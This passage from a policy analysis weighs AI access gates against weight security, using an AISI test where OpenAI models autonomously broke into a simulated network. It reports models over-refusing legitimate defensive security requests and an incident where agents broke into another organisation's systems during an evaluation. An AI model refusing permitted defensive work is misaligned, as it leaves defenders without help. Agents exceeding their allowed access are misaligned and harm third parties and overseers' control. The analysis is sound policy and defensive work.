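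Conner wants Congress to let the executive temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Such a power would have suited the June emergency better than an export control, because officials could have suspended Fable 5 for everyone for a fixed number of days and told Anthropic which flaw to fix, without affecting the vetted users of Mythos 5.

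### Laws that require a security plan

Some laws let a developer write its own security plan and then require it to follow that plan. Whether the plan contains a usable threat model depends on what the law makes the developer specify.

| Law or code | What the developer must describe | How it refers to the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | A "Security Goal" and measures to meet it | "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors" |
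| California's SB 53 (2025) | How it secures unreleased model weights | "internal or external parties" |
| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | A safety framework that includes cybersecurity | After amendments, close to California's approach |

The EU's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Signatories must state which threat actors their security should stop, taking account of their models' current and expected capabilities. This is the closest of the three to requiring a threat model, because a regulator can ask why a developer left out a particular threat actor.

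The code still allows a weak description of threat actors. It covers states only as "other expected threat actors", so a developer can argue that it does not expect one. It also names insiders as a group without specifying which ones a developer has to stop. Anthropic signed the code, but its ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state.

The code's security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one the public can already download, and it ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Developers therefore don't have to pay for expensive protection of something an adversary can get elsewhere. However, each developer's exemption depends on what the least careful developer has published, so more models become exempt as open-weight models improve.

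California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law specifies the catastrophic risks it covers, such as a model's expert-level help with a weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident. It is much vaguer about who would cause the harm. It describes possible thieves only as internal or external parties, which includes everyone, so a developer can comply with this wording without saying whether its security would stop a criminal syndicate, let alone a state.

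The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own published framework. A developer that promises strong protection therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises little. Publication may reduce the incentive to promise little, because customers and critics can compare promises. But developers may redact details for reasons such as trade secrets and security, which makes the most important parts hard to compare.

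California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. Theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and quietly used it for research, the developer might never have to report the theft, even after discovering it. The law would do little to help officials learn how often foreign governments succeed in stealing model weights.

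The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further on adversaries, requiring protection against unauthorised access or misuse, "including by sophisticated actors". The state later amended the act to bring it closer to California's. The original phrase was vague, but it would have made it harder for developers to plan only for amateurs. A better clause would require developers to state the assumed adversary's budget, time and starting access, and to publish at least the class of attacker that an outside tester confirmed their security could stop.

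### Chips and DNA synthesis

A government can also control physical goods the adversary needs instead of the model itself. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The adversary here is a state, or a company under its influence, that wants enough computing power to train or run leading models on a large scale.

Chip controls are one of the few instruments that can slow a capable state without working perfectly. If a rival wants 100,000 chips and smugglers deliver 5,000, the rival gets only 5% of the computing power it wanted. By contrast, a single leaked copy of a model's weights gives a thief the whole model. Chip controls do much less to stop a small group, or to restrict a fixed capability that needs fewer chips each year.

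Critics doubt that the controls have slowed China much. An opinion article in Lawfare argues that the American lead narrowed during three years of tighter restrictions, and that trying to preserve it may have sped up its loss. It reports that on OpenRouter, which routes requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Usage reflects price and openness as well as ability, so this is weak evidence about who has the best models. The narrowing lead is better evidence that the controls failed to preserve a large one, but nobody knows how quickly Chinese developers would have advanced with unlimited chips.

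Remote access creates another gap, because a company that can't buy chips may be able to rent them in a data centre abroad. A law covering remote access would help if it required cloud companies to identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power. It could do this without making them identify everyone who uses a chatbot.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Someone who has downloaded the model may still need many chips to run it for thousands of users or to launch large-scale automated attacks, but someone who wants one answer needs much less hardware.

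For biological weapons, DNA synthesis is a better chokepoint than chips. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This stops people who could use the material but can't make it themselves, including those who got their instructions from an open-weight model. Screening offers little protection against a state programme, which can make its own DNA. Machines that let laboratories make DNA in-house will also weaken screening unless their manufacturers build in similar checks.

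DNA sellers that don't screen orders can undermine the screening system, just as careless AI developers can undermine safeguards. The US government's 2024 framework worked through federal research funding, so it did not bind privately funded buyers. A law covering every seller and buyer would close that gap within one country, though not for orders placed abroad. It would also burden the public much less than most controls on AI, because few people ever need to order DNA.

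## One capability judged against two adversaries

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a well-defended company network without human help. A lone criminal could use this ability to make money, and a foreign state might want to steal a model that has it. A developer needs different controls against each adversary, so it has to decide how much to spend on each set.

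### The December test

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test on Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, this one had no weak route planted for models to find. AISI gave each model the goal of gaining administrative control of the research systems and no further help.

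GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The model succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate is unlikely to be below about 78%. At that rate, it would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row (0.78^12). But every run attacked the same network, so we can't infer from this test how often the model would get into other companies' networks.

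AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. The network had automated security software but no security team to notice an intrusion and respond. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it did not give them login details. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the models began like an attacker who already had a foothold.

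A criminal with an ordinary account would face the safeguards and have to gain a foothold first. A state with a stolen copy of the model could remove the safeguards, and its intelligence service has experience gaining footholds and avoiding notice. The test therefore better indicates what a state could do with a stolen model than what a criminal could do with the public product.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. AISI describes its results as a lower bound. It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and a skilled person directing a model might do better than the model alone.

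### A lone criminal

Suppose the adversary is one person who wants money, has an ordinary customer account and knows little about hacking. Lack of skill is a much smaller obstacle than it used to be. Sperisen and colleagues found that novices struggled with the harder practice challenges even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. People with no cyber expertise can now solve the same challenges in under an hour if they can install an AI coding agent.

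Cost isn't much of an obstacle either. At $168 a run, an amateur with the $1,000 budget RAND assumes could afford 5 runs, compared with only 2 at GPT-6 Astra's price. Five median runs, one after another, would take 77 hours, which fits within the several days RAND allows. The $10,000 RAND allows a lone professional would buy 59 runs, and the $1 million it allows a criminal syndicate would buy about 5,950.

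A real company with a security team would usually be harder to break into than AISI's network. But even if only one attempt in ten succeeded, an amateur with five attempts would have a 41% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.9^5). Raising the assumed budget to $10,000 makes the threat worse but leads to the same decision. Price no longer keeps small actors out, so the developer has to rely on the access gate (the refusals, classifiers and identity checks on the public service).

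Now suppose a thousand such amateurs would each spend $1,000 on attempts in a year.

| Gate | Criminals who get through | Attempts | Expected break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Stops 90% | 100 | 500 | 50 |
| Stops 99% | 10 | 50 | 5 |

Either gate is well worth having, but the number of criminals it stops can be a misleading measure of its effect, because one syndicate that gets through with $1 million could make more attempts than all thousand amateurs combined. The developer should also limit how much of this work an unverified account can do, and look for groups of accounts that split it up.

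Nobody has published the share of criminals that a real gate stops. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) has the closest figure, reporting that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share that got through fell by almost four-fifths, to 8.5%. But these are percentages of requests, and one person can make many. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of getting at least one answer. A break-in needs many answers, which helps the defender, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. The share of criminals stopped could therefore be well above or below 91.5%.

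### What the gate costs defenders

Defenders and attackers use much of the same vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* examined 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend computer systems. When a defensive request contained words associated with attacks, models refused it 2.72 times as often as a neutral request with the same meaning. Scale Labs reports that models refused 18.9% of requests for help responding to an incident, but none of the requests to analyse logs. Refusals based on wording obstruct defenders most when they are under attack and have the least time to rephrase.

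Vetted users may still be refused. OpenAI's specialised model for vetted users completed 95% of advanced cyber requests in its August test, but SecurityBrief UK reports that the standard model completed only 2% through Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of OpenAI's trusted-access programme. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), Blue removes the safeguards around the model, so most of the remaining refusals probably came from the model's own training. Blue may still help with ordinary defensive work, but someone who needs to test an attack has to qualify for the upper tier.

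The harm a stricter gate does depends on how many security workers it blocks. Suppose 100,000 of them use the model. A gate that stops 90% of criminals blocks 2% of these workers, and one that stops 99% blocks 10%. The stricter gate prevents 45 more break-ins but blocks 8,000 more workers. If more than about one in 178 of those 8,000 would have used the model to prevent a break-in, the stricter gate does more harm than good.

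If identity checks restored access for 80% of the newly blocked defenders, only 1,600 would remain blocked. The stricter gate would then be worthwhile unless more than about one in 36 of those 1,600 would have prevented a break-in. So a developer that wants a very strict public gate should set up trusted access first, with enough staff to approve people quickly. OpenAI did this only partly with GPT-6 Astra. It planned to open advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and then expand access through Daybreak Blue, and it accepted that the safeguards would initially cause more friction than it ultimately intended.

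Access restrictions can at least be ready soon. OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. The restrictions probably won't be useful for long, because open-weight models have recently trailed the leading closed models at hacking by about four to seven months. If that continues, anyone could download a model comparable to Astra in the first half of 2027. A government could help by reviewing models before release and suspending a faulty one for all users.

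### A state that wants the model

Now suppose the adversary is a leading state whose intelligence service wants to steal GPT-6.2 Astra's weights. A gate that stops 99% of criminals protects no better against this theft than one that stops 90%, because the state would run the stolen copy without the gate.

A state that already employs skilled hackers would gain less ability than the criminal, but it could attack on a much larger scale. RAND's standard state operation has 100 people, a year and up to $10 million. At $168 a run, that money would buy about 59,500 attempts, enough to keep more than 100 running day and night for the year. A state using stolen weights would pay for its own chips instead, so its costs could be quite different. OpenAI also could not see which networks that state was attacking.

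SL4, RAND's security level for defending against standard state operations, seems right for the hacking ability alone, because a state that could download an equivalent model within months has little reason to make this theft a top priority. But a thief would also get the model's other abilities. If the model could also automate AI research, the developer would need SL5. The model's most valuable ability should determine the security level, even if the public debate is about hacking.

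SL4 also takes too long to build to protect this model. If it takes two years and the open-weight lag stays below seven months, an equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra will have been public for at least 17 months by the time SL4 is finished. The developer should design SL4 for the models it expects to have in two years. For the current model, it can give fewer people access to the weights, require two people to approve sensitive actions, and limit outgoing data.

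OpenAI's experience suggests that a developer can make some security improvements quickly. After its agents broke into another organisation's systems during a hacking evaluation, in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, the company paused some training for two weeks to isolate its training systems better and expand monitoring. It held back some larger runs for longer. OpenAI made these changes to contain its own models. Better isolation also makes theft harder, but two weeks of work is nowhere near enough to reach SL4.

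Slower research may be the biggest drawback of SL4. Suppose SL4 slows research by 10%, or 1.2 months of progress a year, and a theft would wipe out a six-month lead. Judged only by its effect on the lead, SL4 is worthwhile if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 6), for example from 30% to 10%. That slowdown would be hard to justify for a model whose only dangerous ability is hacking. The case for SL4 is much stronger if the model could also speed up the state's research.

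A law requiring developers to publish a security plan could help, provided they must also name the class of attacker they are defending against and let outsiders test their defences.

### The two designs side by side

| | Lone criminal who wants to use the model | State that wants to steal the model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fewer break-ins | No stolen copy of the weights |
| Tolerable leakage | Some, if those who get through do limited damage | Almost none, because one copy is enough |
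| Main controls | Refusals, classifiers, identity checks, limits on use, trusted access | SL4, or SL5 if the model can automate AI research |
| Legal instrument | Review before release, with a power to suspend a model for everyone | A duty to plan for a named class of attacker and pass outside tests |
| Who bears the cost | Security workers, other honest users, and the developer | The developer and its researchers, perhaps with public money |
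| Lead time | Weeks | Years |
| Effect on lawful users | Wrong refusals, vetting and monitoring | Little at SL4, but no public access to a model on an isolated SL5 network |
| Is failure visible? | Often, through jailbreak reports, resold accounts and attacks | Rarely, and perhaps only years later |
| When to lift it | When defences are ready, or when criminals can get an equivalent elsewhere | When the weights are no longer worth stealing, while keeping protection against tampering |

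### Where the two designs affect each other

A state or insider that steals the weights may sell or publish them, and the public gate then stops nobody. In the example with a thousand criminals, expected break-ins would return to 500 a year. With a 99% gate, a 1% chance of such a leak at the start of each year would add about five expected break-ins (1% × 495), doubling the total from five to ten. With a 90% gate, the same chance would add less than a tenth to the total. Weight security therefore matters more as the public gate gets better, even for a developer that worries only about criminals.

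A state can also sign up as an ordinary customer, for instance to distil the model. OpenAI's *Security* page lists a September 2026 announcement that the company had disrupted a coordinated distillation campaign. Having to pay a few thousand dollars for a false identity might deter an amateur but not a state. However, OpenAI would see the requests, which makes an ordinary account unattractive for a state's most sensitive operations. Strict checks for access to the least restricted models help against both adversaries.

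Access to the model may also make it easier to steal other models. Zero Energy imitates a company that, like an AI developer, does sensitive research. With this model, a criminal whom RAND would once have put in its lowest class might attempt an attack that used to need a professional team. Real developers have security staff and much larger networks, so the test doesn't show that such an attack would succeed. Still, developers should assume that ordinary criminals are now better able to steal model weights, and that weak access restrictions at one company make every other company's weights harder to protect.

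### Signs of a restriction built for the wrong adversary

- The restriction mostly blocks defenders, while the attackers get help elsewhere. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, writes that increasingly restrictive models are hampering security teams' response to incidents. Meanwhile, Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers are using cheap open models and illegal resellers of access. If a developer sees both problems, tightening refusals further will probably hurt defenders more than attackers.
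- The developer cites jailbreak tests to show that a foreign state can't get its model. A refusal rate of 91.5% says nothing about how hard it is to copy the weights.
- The company is paying for shielded rooms while resellers sell access to its public service. It may need the rooms for a later model, but its immediate problem is the criminals who are already customers.
- The restriction uses nationality to stop ordinary crime, which domestic criminals also commit.
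- Outside testers have attacked the chat product but never the company's network, although the safety policy names a state as the adversary. The opposite mistake is to test only the network when the policy is mainly about public misuse.
- Managers report the share of attempted thefts they stopped as if it measured success, although one theft is enough.

A single warning sign may have an innocent explanation. For instance, defenders may get many refusals because a new classifier needs adjustment. But if refusals stay high for months and the developer still can't name an adversary that the restriction stops, the developer should redesign it.

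### Events that should reopen the decision

The most likely event is the release of an open-weight model that can break into a network like Zero Energy. The developer could then relax its gate for this ability. A closed model with the same ability and weak safeguards would also make the gate less useful. AISI expects to test other developers' models on the network, which would help show when this happens.

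The developer should also reconsider the decision if prices fall sharply, because a tenfold fall would give an amateur as many attempts as RAND's lone professional can afford today. The developer would then need tighter limits on use, since the same spending cap would allow many more attacks. Price differences this large already exist between models on easier work. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that individual tasks cost about $12.50 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

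In the next version of the network, AISI will test models that start outside it separately from models that already have a foothold. Success from outside would make the lone criminal more worrying. If models succeed only with a foothold, the result would mainly matter for attackers who can get one by other means, such as insiders and intelligence services. A test with active defenders would matter at least as much, because the one-in-ten success rate in the criminal example is only a guess.

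If a developer suspects that its model's weights have been stolen, it should reconsider both decisions at once. It would need to find out whether anyone had passed on a copy, and it should warn defenders before it has proof, because waiting could use up the time they need to prepare. The developer should also review weight security immediately if there is evidence that the model can do much of the work of AI research, even if its hacking ability hasn't changed.
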